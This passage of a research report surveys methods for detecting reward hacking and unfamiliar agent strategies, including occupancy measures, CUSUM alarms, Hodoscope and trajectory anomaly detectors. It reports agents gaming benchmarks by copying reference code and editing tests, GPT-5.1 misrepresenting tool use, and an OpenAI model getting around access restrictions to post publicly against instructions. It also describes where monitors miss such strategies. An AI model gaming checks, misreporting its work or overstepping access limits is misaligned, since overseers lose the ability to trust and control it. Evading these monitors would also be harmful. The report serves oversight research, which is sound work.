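|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Highway merge, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed rewarded instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
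| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

In the bottleneck task, nine problematic and three acceptable policies make 27 pairs with one of each, and the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence ranked 24 of them correctly. In the pandemic task it ranked 19 of 42 correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing. It was also close to guessing on the merge task that rewarded speed instead of commute time, where the large networks stopped their cars. Every detector ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on at least one task.

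The range did much better than the mean in the last two tasks, perhaps because averaging hides a few large differences at decisive moments. But it did worse in the other three. An organisation could not tell in advance which to use, because it would not know what kind of change to expect.

These numbers are also rough. One author labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones. With only three acceptable policies in a task, a different score for one could move the result by up to 33 percentage points. The paper's second measure, the F-1 score, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. All three detectors reached 0.824 on the first merge task in the table. A detector that flagged all ten policies would have scored the same, because seven were problematic.

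Later papers report better results on other tests. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses a separate detector for each kind of reward hacking, with AUROCs from 76.3% to 84.7%. Together the detectors reach an F1 score of 0.80, 10 to 15 points above established anomaly detectors on the same data. Language models that read an agent's record do better still, at 96% for the best three in *RH-Detect* (2026), but the record must be in words.

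### One different turn

Comparing actions can understate how far a policy has moved, and better formulas cannot entirely fix this. For example, suppose a cleaning robot works for 100 steps. Under the approved policy, it turns left at the first step, enters a storeroom and spends the other 99 steps following the walls. Under a retrained policy, it turns right, enters a laboratory and then makes the same movements. The actions differ in only 1% of the steps, but the robot is in a different room for the other 99%.

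The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 at the first step. If the trusted policy would also follow the walls in the laboratory, the divergence is 0 at every later step, so the mean is 0.01 and the range is 1. The range would also be 1 if the robot had only paused for one step in the storeroom. If the trusted policy has never been in a laboratory, its choices there may be meaningless, and the reviewer would learn little from comparing the robot's choices with them.

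*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), later retitled *Correlated Proxies*, uses the example of a self-driving car on a coastal road above a cliff. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn barely changes the car's action probabilities but can send it over the edge. To use invented numbers, if the new policy has a 0.1% chance of the fatal turn at each step and the approved policy has none, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0005 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of going over the edge is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

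The opposite error is also possible. A robot that cleans a room clockwise instead of anticlockwise may take a different action at nearly every step but still cover the same floor. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the car's fatal turn would go off constantly for this robot.

### Comparing the situations an agent visits

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation, or in each combination of situation and action. For a policy π, a situation *s* and an action *a*, the definition is

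μ_π(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σ γᵗ 1{*sₜ* = *s*, *aₜ* = *a*}].

The term in curly brackets is 1 when the agent is in situation *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*, and 0 otherwise, and E_π averages over many runs. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor in front makes the shares add up to 1. For runs of fixed length, one can drop the discount and count steps. In the robot's case, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' shares of situations is 0.99, which matches the 99% of steps spent in the wrong room.

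This measure comes with a guarantee. Let *J* be a policy's average reward, on any scale where each step earns between 0 and 1. Then, for every such reward,

|*J*(π) − *J*(π_ref)| ≤ Σ |μ_π(*s*, *a*) − μ_ref(*s*, *a*)|,

where π_ref is the approved policy. If the sum is 0.05, no such reward can have fallen by more than 0.05, including goals that nobody has written down. The equivalent bound for action probabilities is looser by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The guarantee covers averages only, though. A new policy could stay within 0.05 and still spend 2% of its steps somewhere dangerous, so a plant or hospital would need separate limits for rare, serious outcomes.

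To compare the two measures, Laidlaw and colleagues divided each training run into ten segments and recorded whether the agent was reward hacking in each segment. They counted the agent as hacking if it earned more of the flawed reward than the safe policy but did worse on the real goal. Then they checked how well each measure of distance from the safe policy predicted hacking.

| Setting | AUROC, situations and actions visited | AUROC, action probabilities |
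|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Highway merge | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Insulin dosing | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy scored higher in all four settings, with a clear lead in the insulin task. These scores are not comparable with those from Polynomaly, where each case is a finished policy rather than a segment of training. On the highway merge, comparing action probabilities scored 0.98 here, while similar comparisons scored as low as 53% in Polynomaly's merge tasks. Much of the apparent progress since 2022 may therefore come from easier cases. Comparing the two columns is more informative because both measures were tested on the same segments.

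### Estimating occupancy in practice

For a robot in two rooms, software can count how often each situation occurs. But most agents almost never meet the same situation twice, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the old policy's situations and actions from the new policy's. If it learns perfectly, its score for each combination of situation and action is log(μ_π/μ_ref), so a combination ten times as common under the new policy scores about 2.3. The average of these scores over everything the new policy does is the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures. In the insulin simulation, the network's scores were close to the exact values.

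A discriminator could also help the reviewer, who can start with the situations it scores highest. But it will use any difference between the two sets of data. If the old records are from June and the new ones from December, it may learn to recognise winter clothing rather than a change in the policy.

The choice of distance affects how much rare situations count. Suppose the approved policy spent 0.1% of its time in a situation and the new policy spends 5%. That change adds about 0.025 to half the sum of absolute differences. It adds about 2.4 to the chi-squared divergence, Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)²/μ_ref, which divides by how often the approved policy visited the situation.

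Liu, Sun and Zheng show in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) why unfamiliar situations deserve this extra weight. They assume only that the reward roughly matches the real goal in the situations that a reference policy visits. This assumption sets no limit on how bad the real outcome could be in situations the reference policy never visits. They trained agents against the worst goal consistent with the assumption, and in five settings these agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the earlier occupancy penalty. They also found that the method depends heavily on accurate estimates of occupancy, which are hardest to get for situations that rarely occur.

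Comparing occupancy has no advantage over comparing actions for a language model that only answers a prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is the same for both in this case, because only one sequence of words leads to each text. They expect few other kinds of environment to meet the proof's conditions.

Averages can hide a new strategy in language models too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can exploit a flaw in its reward, for example by adopting a flattering tone, while its overall KL divergence from the original model hardly changes. In the experiments in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a growing share of responses exploited the reward, rather than all responses shifting slightly. That share reached 26% in a test of flattery, 40% in a test of padded answers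 and 42% in a test of coding tasks.

An agent could also adopt a new strategy in only some runs. If the cleaning robot enters the laboratory in three runs out of 100, its total occupancy differs from the approved one by about 3%, which an organisation might well ignore. Scored separately, each of those three runs differs by 99%, so it makes sense to score single runs as well as the total.

### Distance and harm

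A large distance shows that a policy has changed but not whether the change is bad. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four small grid worlds. They compared a good policy trained on the real goal, a reward-hacking policy and the original policy. For each of ten training runs per world, they checked whether any penalty on occupancy distance would rank the good policy first.

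No penalty worked in any run in a world where the agent moves rocks and diamonds. In three other worlds, the number of successful runs out of ten depended on the distance and the type of policy: at most three where the agent waters tomatoes, none to six where it moves boxes, and four to ten where the supervisor is absent. Laidlaw and colleagues had found a more favourable case in their own tomato world, where the good policy was closer to the safe policy in occupancy than the hacking policy was, although it was further away in action probabilities.

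This is a serious problem for a training method, because a penalty strong enough to prevent the hack may also prevent the improvement. It is less serious for a trigger, which only has to send both policies to a person who can tell them apart. But reviewers will see many improvements among the alarms, especially when the agent is still learning quickly.

Opryshko and colleagues suggest a check that runs before the policy changes. When a new experience brings a reward the agent didn't expect, their method forecasts two versions of the agent, one that learns from the experience and one that does not. It estimates how well each would do by the agent's current standards, and if the version that learns would do worse, it discards the experience. In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the real goal.

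The method treats every experience as a proposed change, which partly substitutes for the change request that a learning agent doesn't otherwise submit. An organisation could send the rejected experiences to a reviewer instead of discarding them. But the check needs some initial data free of reward hacking, and it adds computation for each forecast. It also became less reliable in one environment when the researchers increased the number of supervisors shown from one to ten, although this changed only what the agent saw.

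### Describing a run with a few numbers

An organisation can summarise each run with a few numbers, called a behaviour descriptor, instead of comparing every action or situation. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used descriptors in novelty search, a method that evolves new policies by rewarding unfamiliar behaviour instead of progress towards a goal. In their maze experiments, the descriptor was the robot's final position. A policy counted as novel if its robot ended up far from the nearest end points reached by earlier policies.

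The same idea can be used to detect a new strategy instead of encouraging it. The cleaning robot's final position alone would reveal its trip to the laboratory. For the warehouse agent, the descriptor might consist of the average gap between workers and forklifts, the share of restocking done at night and the number of orders in a round. A reviewer can immediately understand an alarm about any of these, but not one about a rise in Jensen-Shannon divergence.

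A few descriptors can miss a change in strategy. Those three numbers, for example, would not change if the agent began using barcode scans to decide that an aisle was empty. On the highway, the longest time that any car stands still would have revealed the new strategy immediately, but that measure is easier to think of after seeing the stopped cars. A few descriptors therefore work better alongside a general measure such as occupancy than in place of it.

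Software can also learn a descriptor from data. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, trained a network to turn images from a robot's wrist camera into lists of numbers and stored the lists from normal runs. During a task, the system finds the stored list nearest to the current one. If the distance between them is too large, the robot pauses and, if necessary, moves slightly or starts again. The checks made the robots more successful at reaching for a door handle and placing an object in a bowl, but the robots sometimes stopped when they could have continued.

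This system compares situations, so it also reacts when a person covers the door handle, even if the policy hasn't changed. The cause hardly matters for a robot that needs to avoid accidents, but someone reviewing new strategies needs to know whether the change was in the agent's policy or its environment.

### Detecting a lasting change over time

The measured distance varies from day to day even if the policy stays the same, because the tasks vary. A small but lasting rise is hard to see against this variation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on simulated faults in an agent's surroundings or sensors. The best detector for a sudden switch reached an AUROC of 0.997, while the best for gradual drift reached 0.869. When the effects of the agent's own actions changed, the best score was only 0.636. These are changes in the environment rather than the policy, but gradual policy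 changes are probably harder to detect than sudden ones for the same reason.

A standard method for finding small, lasting changes is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. It adds up the evidence from successive days:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − μ₀ − *k*), starting from *S₀* = 0.

Here *xₜ* is the distance on day *t*, and μ₀ is the usual distance under the approved policy. The allowance *k* is normally half the rise one wants to detect. On an ordinary day *xₜ* is below μ₀ + *k*, so the sum shrinks or stays at zero. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a limit, *h*.

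Suppose the warehouse agent's occupancy distance is usually about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the organisation wants to catch a lasting rise of 4. Then *k* is 2, and each day adds the distance minus 12. In this invented series, the agent changes its strategy at the start of day 6, and its average distance rises from 10 to 14.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
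| Distance, *xₜ* | 8 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| *xₜ* − 12 | −4 | −2 | +3 | −4 | −3 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| Sum, *Sₜ* | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

A limit on single days would not work here because the highest distance after the change is 15, which the unchanged agent had already reached on day 3. CUSUM separates the two cases because the evidence from day 3 disappears the next day, while the evidence after day 6 accumulates. With *h* at 8, the alarm sounds on day 10, the fifth day of the new strategy. Lowering *h* to 5 brings the alarm forward to day 8, but lowering it to 3 would have caused a false alarm on day 3.

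In this example, the sum grows by about 2 a day after a change, so the delay is roughly *h*/2 days. A jump to a distance of 20 would add 8 in one day and set off the alarm at once. A lasting rise of 1 point would seldom set off the alarm, because the rise is smaller than the allowance.

Raising *h* usually prevents many false alarms for a modest increase in delay. Suppose the daily distances are independent and normally distributed, and *k* is half a standard deviation. Raising *h* from four standard deviations to five then lengthens the average time to a false alarm from about 340 days to about 930. The average delay in catching a rise of one standard deviation grows only from about eight days to about ten. Real distances often don't meet these assumptions. For example, a busy week can raise the distance for several days in a row, so an organisation should check the false-alarm rate on its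 own records. How many false alarms it can accept depends on how much time its reviewers have.

AUROC does not measure detection delay, so a test of such detectors should report delay separately. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm, as well as the rate of alarms in fault-free runs. If a detector never responds, the paper records the delay as at least the rest of the run, so that missed faults stay in the results. The paper also treats each of its ten trained policies as one observation, because thousands of steps from the same policy are not independent.

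### Baselines that absorb slow drift

CUSUM works only if μ₀ stays at the value the reviewers set. Suppose that when they approved the warehouse agent, it did 20% of its restocking while a worker was in the next aisle, and that this share then rises by half a percentage point a day. This example ignores day-to-day variation and uses the same *k* and *h* as before, in percentage points.

With a fixed baseline of 20%, the sum starts to grow on day 5 and reaches 10.5 on day 10, when the share is 25% and the alarm sounds. Suppose the software instead compares each day's share with the average of the previous five days. That average lags three days behind, so the difference is never more than 1.5 points. This is less than the allowance of 2, so the sum stays at zero for as long as the drift continues. After 100 days, 70% of the restocking happens next to a worker, and the alarm has not sounded.

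Some detectors update themselves for good reasons. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that looks for corrupted or unfamiliar observations by comparing a policy network's internal response with its usual responses. Those responses change during training, so the detector regularly recalculates what is usual from recent data. This suits a detector meant to keep bad observations out of the training, but it would not suit a trigger for new strategies.

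A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because an agent's behaviour can change when its environment does, even if its policy stays the same. In December the warehouse may handle twice as many orders, and an agent with the same policy will restock more often while workers are nearby. To tell this from a change of policy, the organisation can run the old and new versions on December's orders in a simulation, much as a bank compares its models on the same loans. If only the new version produces the rise, the policy has changed.

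## Finding unfamiliar strategies in the records of language-model agents

A simulated car has only a few possible actions, and software can count the places a cleaning robot visits. A language-model agent is harder to compare with an approved version because its trajectory is mostly text: its reasoning, the commands it ran and the replies it received. Two runs that follow the same strategy may share hardly any sentences, and a run with a new strategy may read much like the others.

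An organisation can use another language model, called a judge, to read the trajectories. Good judges recognise many kinds of misconduct from a description. But nobody can describe a strategy that no one has thought of yet, so a search for new strategies has to work without a description.

### Why a judge can pass a new fault

SWE-bench tests coding agents by asking them to repair known faults in real software projects. The first evaluation of a model named iQuest-Coder-V1 used an outdated set-up that left the reference solutions in each project's version history, where the agent could read them. In some runs, the agent looked up the solution instead of working out the repair. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one of these look-ups to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and asked it to look for suspicious or problematic patterns. Claude described the look-up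 as "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers had described it.

Programmers read version histories every day, so the action itself was not unusual. It was wrong only because the solution should not have been there. This is one judge's answer about one action, and a judge that read the whole run might have done better. A list of known faults would have helped little unless it already included this one. For example, a judge that checks the travel agent's records only for overspending, overnight flights and wrong dates would not flag a pair of separate tickets.

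Sometimes the text does not contain the evidence. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied an agent that served simulated airline and shop customers. Success depended on the final state of a database, not on the conversation, so an agent that gave up too early could end with the same polite message as one that had finished the job. Mistral-24B, a mid-sized open model used to judge the runs, labelled 99% of them as failures. Ranking the runs by its estimated probability of failure gave an AUROC of 0.43, which is no better than guessing.

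Judges do better when they can compare runs. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) collected 517 coding runs written by a language model and checked by three software engineers. About half contained reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached an F1 score of 45% when it read one run at a time and 63% when it read several together. A higher share of honest runs in a group also helped, presumably because they gave the judge more examples of normal work on such tasks.

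### Comparing groups of agents

Zhong and colleagues use comparison on a much larger scale and leave the verdict to a person. Their tool, Hodoscope, takes the trajectories of two or more groups of agents and looks for actions that are common in one group and rare in the others. It works in five steps:

1. Software splits each trajectory into single actions, such as one command together with the reply it produced.
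2. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent purpose. It leaves out the names of files and projects, and it must report a failed action as a failure.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then uses these lists to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
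4. For each group, the software estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. It ranks the group's actions for a reviewer, starting where the group differs most from the others.

The summaries are meant to keep actions from clustering by subject. Searching for a definition in a web framework and searching for one in an algebra library are the same kind of action, but the commands contain different words. Good summaries put both actions in the same place on the map.

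The fourth step uses a simple difference. At a point *p* on the map, the score for group *g* is

Δ_g(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − [1/(*K* − 1)] Σ *f*_h(*p*),

where *K* is the number of groups, *f*_g is the estimated density of group *g*, and the sum runs over every other group *h*. Suppose five models run the same tasks. If running the project's tests has a density of 0.40 in every group, the score there is zero, however often the agents do it. If one model has a density of 0.30 in some corner of the map and the other four average 0.02, the score is 0.28, and the reviewer should look there early.

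Ranking by this score alone would give the reviewer dozens of nearly identical actions from the same part of the map. Hodoscope therefore multiplies a weight based on the score by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. Once the list includes an action from one cluster, an action from a different cluster is more likely to come next. Actions in ordinary parts of the map keep a small weight, so they can still appear. The reviewer can also ignore the ranking and click on any point in a coloured version of the map to read the original action.

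Zhong and colleagues compared different models on the same tasks, and one model on different sets of tasks. An organisation could use their method to compare the approved version of its agent with a retrained version on the same tasks. Zhong and colleagues did not test this comparison, but the method suits it well because most differences between the groups would come from the retraining.

### How soon a reviewer reaches the problem

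Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on three collections of coding runs with a total of more than 63,000 actions. The first came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. They compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models on it. The second came from ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. They compared GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on the original, solvable versions. The third contained the iQuest runs on SWE-bench and runs by four other models.

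For each collection, the researchers wrote a strict rule to identify clearly wrong actions, such as editing a test file in ImpossibleBench. They measured how far down the list a reviewer would have to read to reach the first one. The ranks in the table are averages over ten repetitions, each using a random half of the actions.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench (iQuest) |
|---|---|---|---|
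| Actions in the group under review | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Share that broke the rule | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Rank of first problem, Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where Hodoscope without them performed slightly worse than reviewing actions in random order. The comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two collections, the reviewer would have reached the problem almost as quickly by starting with whatever the group did most often. That makes sense for Commit0, where more than a sixth of the actions were problematic. The evidence for the central idea therefore comes mainly from ImpossibleBench.

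The method does not seem to need the best models. The ranks were 2, 2 and 4 with a summariser and an embedding model from 2024. Processing the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench collection cost about $35 with the newer models, or about 0.3 cents an action.

When a bad action has a low rank, the reviewer sees it early but may not recognise it. On average, only 1.2 of the first 20 actions on the list broke the rule in ImpossibleBench, and 1.3 in SWE-bench. A reviewer working quickly could dismiss a look-up in the version history, as Claude did.

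Commit0 provides some evidence that people can recognise a problem nobody has reported before. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 had a cluster of actions that read the project's history. Zhong and colleagues opened a few of them and found that the agent was copying the original code, which the benchmark had left accessible by mistake. The discovery took less than ten minutes. After they reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as expected if the agent now had to write the code itself.

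The scores of four other models fell by about 12.5 points each. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so each of these models probably lost two tasks out of 16, and chance could explain part of the drop for any single model. MiniMax-M2.5 lost the equivalent of five tasks. Still, all five models' scores fell, and several of the models had been getting credit for copying on a benchmark that people were using to compare agents.

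### Using a discovery to instruct a judge

Once a reviewer has found a new fault, a judge can look for it in every later run. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench. They added six examples of cheating, picked from Hodoscope's map, to the judge's instructions, most with a comment explaining what was wrong. The instructions already told the judge to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests.

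| Judge | AUROC before | AUROC with examples | Cheating caught before | Caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The last two columns show the share of cheating runs that each judge caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable runs. The examples helped the two weakest judges rank the runs but worsened the performance of the strongest, which missed 42% of cheating runs with the examples, up from 14% without them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the strongest judge focus on particular patterns and rely less on its own reasoning.

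The experiment used only one set of examples on one benchmark, so a different selection might have done less damage. But the result shows that adding new discoveries to a judge's instructions can make the judge worse. An organisation should therefore keep a set of labelled runs and test the judge on them before and after each addition. It could also give the new examples to a separate judge and leave the general one unchanged.

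### What the comparison can miss

Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group. If every group has the same bad habit, the densities cancel out and hide it, much as a habit that began before monitoring counts as normal. Comparison with a model that behaves differently might still reveal the habit.

Rare behaviour is also hard to spot, because a few points do not form a visible cluster. The travel agent's first pair of separate tickets would be one point among thousands. By the time there were enough points to notice, the agent would have sold tickets with the same risk to many travellers. Hodoscope can therefore help reviewers discover a habit, but it cannot stop the agent before its first use of a new strategy.

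Splitting the trajectories into single actions can also hide strategies that span several actions. The travel agent's two purchases each look ordinary, and their summaries might not mention that both are for the same journey. Longer units, such as all the actions that complete one booking, would be better for finding such strategies, although Zhong and colleagues did not test them.

Many of the differences on the map will be harmless. For example, one model may debug differently from another. Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave the reviewer to decide which differences matter.

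### Detectors that learn from normal runs

A reviewer can study a map once a week, but a trigger that has to act during a run needs a quick score. One approach is to train a small network on normal trajectories and flag any run that does not resemble them. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, did this with 5,752 runs from two public collections. The network learns two things:

- **Whether the steps form a familiar sequence.** One part reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 numbers, and another part tries to rebuild the steps from those numbers. After training, it should rebuild familiar sequences well and strange ones badly.
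- **Whether the steps suit the task.** A third part turns the description of the task into another 128 numbers. Training pulls these towards the numbers for the task's own run and pushes them away from those for other tasks' runs.

Keeping the steps in order is important. Simpler detectors that averaged the steps into one list of numbers reached an F1 score of at most 0.69, because a single strange step hardly changes the average. Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. It takes about 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the language-model judges in Advani's comparison took 557 to 892 milliseconds.

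Advani created the bad runs in those tests by having GPT-5 insert one to three steps into normal runs, with instructions that the steps must be "logically inconsistent with the sequence". In one example, an agent arranging a customer's phone services suddenly searches for new apps to download. In another, an agent looking up music charts closes the music app halfway through. Advani also used artificial faults to set the detector's threshold, and acknowledges a risk of circularity.

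A new strategy usually has no such misplaced step. The travel agent searches, compares, buys one ticket and then buys another, and each step follows sensibly from the one before. The sequence detector might still flag the sequence if no normal run contained two purchases, but Advani's tests don't show whether it would.

Advani also tested the detector on runs from two outside collections. It flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security test and 92% of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Neither collection contains normal runs, so the tests could not measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every run would have scored 100%. The detector's F1 score also fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more, and many coding agents take far more than eleven steps.

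In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made their artificial faults more coherent by changing one step of a good run and having a language model continue as though the mistake had been part of the plan. In the resulting runs, the agent fails at the task, completes it with wasted steps, or carries on when it should have stopped. They then trained a small language model on more than 60,000 runs, half normal and half corrupted, so TrajAD, unlike Trajectory Guard, learns directly from examples of the faults it has to find.

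TrajAD reached an F1 score of 81.8% and identified the exact faulty step, with a recognisable explanation, in 53.8% of cases. The same model without the training scored 70.4% and 5.5%. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without runs from simulated physical environments, such as household tasks, and tested it on such runs. Its F1 score was 83.1%, almost the same as a version trained on all environments. This is encouraging for an organisation whose agent moves to a new kind of work, but the faults belonged to the same three types, so the test does not show that TrajAD can detect a new type.

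TrajAD's three types could miss a strategy like the code copying in Commit0. The agent completed its task, stopped when it was finished and took about a quarter of the time that honest work required, so none of the types describes that run.

Failures that arise naturally are harder to detect than many inserted ones. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector from 64 successful runs of their customer-service agent and tested it on 660 runs in all. Comparing a run's text with that of the successful runs gave an AUROC of 0.55. Counting the steps did better, at 0.72, because failed runs tended to take more steps. The agent's activations, the numbers inside its network as it decides what to do, gave the best result, 0.79. That fell to 0.62 when Naagarajan and Streif left out failures in which a tool had reported an error.

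The text comparison's score also depended on which model wrote the customer's half of the conversation. It scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.55 with an open model, although the agent was the same. Most failures in this test were cases of giving up, so they are not new strategies either. But an organisation that buys or builds such a detector should at least check that it does better than counting steps. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector to rank runs for review, not to replace the review.

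*DataTrace* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison of inserted and real faults, in a test of agents that look for the causes of errors in data systems. The ten real incidents had a completely different mix of fault types from the inserted ones, and nearly all of them came from mistaken logic that produced no error message. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, but GPT-5 found the cause in 43% of the inserted cases and 70% of the real ones. Ten incidents are too few for firm conclusions. If the same holds for agents' trajectories, inserted faults can help an organisation choose between detectors but not predict how many real cases the chosen one will catch.

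A better test would use real strategies that surprised people. The organisation could remove every example of one such strategy from the training data and see whether the detector flags it. This would require a collection of such strategies, which few organisations have yet.

### How OpenAI looks for faults nobody has listed

OpenAI has studied two other sources of evidence: the reactions of users and the behaviour of a new model in old conversations.

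In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused the change and grouped similar cases. Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for a small program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant and wrote code that deleted entire rows. The fault was hard to see until the user ran the code and complained.

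More capable judges were better at this work, so the method may improve as models do. But it depends on someone being there to react. An agent that works alone overnight gets no complaints until morning, and a traveller with two separate tickets doesn't complain until the first flight is late. Reviewers can use complaints to identify a bad strategy and update a baseline, but the complaints come too late to prevent the first harm.

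Deployment simulation is meant to find new kinds of misconduct before a model's release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misconduct not yet on OpenAI's list. The researchers add any new kinds to the list, estimate how often each will occur, and check the estimates against real conversations after the release.

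Williams and colleagues know of one significant new fault in ChatGPT across several versions of GPT-5. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". This is close to the kind of change a strategy reviewer needs to hear about, because the agent had found a new use for a permitted tool and was misrepresenting what it did. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. But they ran the audit after release, when they already knew about the behaviour, and they describe the result as limited evidence from one fairly common behaviour.

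For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misconduct. Williams and colleagues aimed to show that no new kind occurred more often than about three times in 100,000. That conclusion assumes, among other things, that the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one retrospective success is weak evidence for this.

Estimating how often a known fault will occur is also difficult. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that such large errors were unusual and that the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.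 OpenAI also warns that it cannot expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing an example.

Simulating an agent is harder than simulating a chat because the agent's commands can change files and contact other systems. Running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the replies of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 runs from OpenAI's own staff. They gave this simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier replies and read-only access to some services. When a test model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.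 When the simulator lacked the extra material, the test model chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

An organisation could use this method whenever it retrains an agent or adds a skill. It would replay last month's tasks with the new version, then compare the new trajectories with the old ones using a tool such as Hodoscope. The method would not help with a strategy that the agent finds by search during a live task.

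### One run, two surprises

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company's staff began to use a model that could work alone for very long periods. It reports that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry about two months earlier, and that during limited internal use it behaved in ways the company's tests had not revealed.

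One case came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model significantly improved the result by inventing a new schedule, which OpenAI calls PowerCool, for reducing the size of the adjustments late in training. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub. To do so, it got around restrictions on its access to the outside world, whereas earlier models had given up when they met those restrictions.

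OpenAI soon closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

The run departed from earlier practice in two ways. It discovered PowerCool, which OpenAI would want to keep, and it posted publicly, which OpenAI had forbidden. A single novelty score for the whole run would not separate the two. A rule that stopped every unfamiliar method might have prevented the discovery, while a working gate on public posting would have prevented only the breach. Such a gate must withstand repeated attempts by the agent to get past it.

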